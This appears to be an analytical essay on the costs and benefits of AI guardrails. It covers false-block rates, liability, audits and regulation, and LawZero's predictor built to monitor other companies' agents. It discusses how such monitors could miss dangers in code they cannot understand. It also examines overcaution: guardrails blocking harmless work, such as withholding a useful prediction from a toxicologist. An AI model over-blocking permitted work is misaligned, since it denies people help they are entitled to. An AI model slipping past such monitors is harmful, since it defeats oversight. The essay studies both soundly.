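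If the guardrail falsely blocks 20 percent of actions worth $1 each, it costs an average of 20 cents per action. If it lowers the probability of harm by one in a million per action, the loss from that harm must exceed $200,000 for the guardrail's benefit to exceed its cost.

| False-block rate | Value of an action | Smallest loss that justifies the guardrail if it cuts risk by one in a million | If it cuts risk by one in a billion |
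|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 20% | $1 | $200,000 | $200 million |
| 90% | $1 | $900,000 | $900 million |
| 20% | $100 | $20 million | $20 billion |

Human review can lower these figures for valuable actions. If a five-minute review costs $5 and lets the harmless action go ahead, a false block on a $100 action costs $5 instead of $100. At a 20 percent false-block rate and a one-in-a-million cut in risk, the break-even loss falls from $20 million to $1 million. For a $1 action, the review costs more than the action is worth, so the company would do better to drop the action.

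A strict guardrail may be better than none and still be worse than a milder one. Suppose a milder guardrail wrongly blocks 1 percent of actions worth $1 each and cuts the risk of harm by 0.9 in a million per action. Switching to the strict one costs another 19 cents per action and cuts the risk by only another 0.1 in a million. The switch pays only if the loss from harm exceeds $1.9 million, even though the strict guardrail would pay at $200,000 if the alternative were no guardrail. This matters for the worst-case rule because a company that rejects that rule can still use the averaging rule or a set of coded checks.

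The calculation gives little guidance about human extinction, because nobody can put a credible price on it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, that would justify a guardrail that blocked everything, but nobody would buy such a guardrail.

### When someone else bears the loss

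The company that runs an agent loses the value of every action the guardrail wrongly blocks, but other people may suffer much of the harm. If the company bears only a share s of the loss L, it will adopt the guardrail only when f × v is less than Δp × s × L.

Suppose the loss is $1 million, the company would bear a tenth of it, and the guardrail again costs 20 cents per action and cuts the risk by one in a million. The guardrail prevents $1 of expected harm per action, so society gains 80 cents. But the company saves only 10 cents and pays 20, so it doesn't adopt the guardrail.

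The gap is widest for catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it owns. A guardrail that cuts the risk of a $10 billion disaster by one in ten billion per action again prevents $1 of expected harm. But a company with $500 million in assets could pay for at most a twentieth of the damage, so the guardrail is worth only 5 cents per action to it, even if the law makes it liable for everything.

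Competition adds to the problem. Bengio told Wiblin that companies and countries face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to cut corners on safety to keep up, even though the result is bad for everyone. In his open letter, he accepts that the heads of AI companies face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the race, but rejects their claim that they must therefore win it.

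Liability raises the share of the loss that the company bears. It works only if victims can trace the harm to the agent and the company can pay. Compulsory insurance would help with payment, and insurers could charge less to companies with effective guardrails. But insurers would need data on rare harms to set such prices. Patriquin also reports that major insurers have balked at covering AI-related losses.

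Liability can also make a company too cautious. Suppose a customer gains $1 from each action, but the company earns only 10 cents from it. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will count each false block as a loss of 10 cents and may adopt a guardrail that costs its customers more than the harm it prevents.

Audits let buyers, insurers and courts check a company's claims about its guardrail. An auditor can measure a false-block rate of 20 percent with a few hundred harmless actions. But confirming that the guardrail prevents a harm that occurs once in a million actions would take millions of trials, so the auditor would have to rely on tests with planted hazards and a review of the guardrail's design.

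Regulation can require every competitor to use a guardrail, so that no company loses customers to a rival without one. The rule would have to specify how much harm the guardrail must catch, because companies would otherwise have good reason to choose one that blocks almost nothing. Competitors in other countries might still escape the rule.

### Safety margins in bridges

Bridge building shows that an industry can adopt expensive safety margins. In their basic strength check, designers of US highway bridges multiply the expected traffic load by 1.75 and the weight of the structure by 1.25. The extra strength costs money, but every bidder has to meet the same code, so none can win a contract by leaving it out.

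Forde uses bridges to explain why people distrust AI. He told Patriquin that drivers rely on the people and rules behind a bridge. An engineer approves the design, inspectors check the structure, and engineers who make serious mistakes can lose their careers. In his view, AI has nothing comparable so far.

The comparison with bridges supports regulation more than it supports the worst-case rule. A bridge built with a safety margin still carries all its traffic, but a guardrail's margin blocks harmless actions, much like a rule that closes the bridge whenever any plausible forecast predicts a dangerous wind. Engineers can also test steel and count trucks, so they know roughly how large a margin they need. Nobody can yet certify the inference error of a general-purpose AI system in this way.

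### LawZero's answer

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, describes LawZero's first product as a guardrail that would monitor other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so it would not compete with frontier models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. She also envisions working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build LawZero's methods into their products, and perhaps eventually offering a new model.

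This largely answers the objection that the world wants agents, because customers could keep the agents they already use. But the guardrail would still block some harmless actions, and customers could remove it as easily as they added it. The predictor would also have to keep up with the agents it supervises. If an agent writes code that the predictor can't understand, the guardrail must either block harmless code or risk missing a danger, as in the zero-day example.

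Bengio also plans to build an agent from the predictor. He told Wiblin that the predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that these estimates can be used to choose actions. He believes similar mathematics can provide the same kind of safety guarantee. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work.

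The paper also addresses the worry that an honest predictor would be less capable than an ordinary language model. According to Claim 4.9, a predictor that approximates its training target well can, in principle, reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. For any unfinished text and each possible next word, one can define a statement that is true if the text continues with that word, whatever follows. The predictor's probabilities for these statements are the next-word probabilities. The special format of the training data adds information about who claimed what and removes nothing, so a successful predictor should retain what it needs to make these predictions.

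The argument is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and say they have not tested whether current training methods meet it. A predictor could retain the necessary information and still cost far more to train or run than an equally capable language model. They also do not plan to start from a trained language model, so LawZero can't simply inherit the abilities of existing ones. Bengio has also suggested that his approach might produce a more capable system than current methods do. Wiblin was skeptical because he would then expect AI companies to be investing more in it. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand the approach, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race might have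 more reason to take the risk, which Bengio found plausible.

Claim 4.9 is about what the predictor can predict, not what the guardrail will let through. There can therefore be a trade-off between safety and usefulness even if, as LawZero said when it released the paper, there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety." In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 percent, but the guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer will cause harm, so the system withholds it. That is sensible, but if the user is a toxicologist working on an antidote, they lose an accurate and useful prediction.

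LawZero now has much more money to test its approach: in September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-center companies Hypertec and 5C, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Nvidia had already donated computing resources in July. But a full frontier-scale model would cost billions, according to Wiblin's account of the interview. Bengio wrote in October that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

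Be Giant reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until customers use them, nobody can measure how many harmless actions they block or whether customers tolerate it. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. In that case, LawZero's design might still have protected people if it had pushed other developers to improve.

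### OpenAI's decision to scrap a model

By late September 2026, OpenAI had scrapped its Astra 6.1 model. Jasper Jackson wrote in *Transformer* that the decision looked right but should not have been OpenAI's to make. When a company makes such decisions itself, it can choose differently next time.

Bengio writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his at a meeting of the UN Security Council, but that they have not done enough about the risks they describe. He adds that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model.

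OpenAI's decision is evidence against the extreme view that competition prevents developers from making any sacrifice, but it is only weak evidence that a developer would accept a guardrail that permanently made its product less useful. In Leike's terms, a company that scraps one model and works on the next accepts a delay, whereas false blocks reduce performance for as long as the guardrail is on. Suppose the delay is six weeks, or about 2 percent of five years. If a guardrail reduced a model's value by 20 percent over the same five years, the loss would equal a full year without the model, almost nine times the loss from the delay.

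A company that scraps a new model can keep selling its existing ones, but a strict guardrail on all its products would affect every customer.

Scrapping a model with serious faults can also be good business, because releasing it may drive customers away. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would keep a guardrail that blocked harmless actions its customers wanted, especially if a competitor offered an equally capable agent without one.
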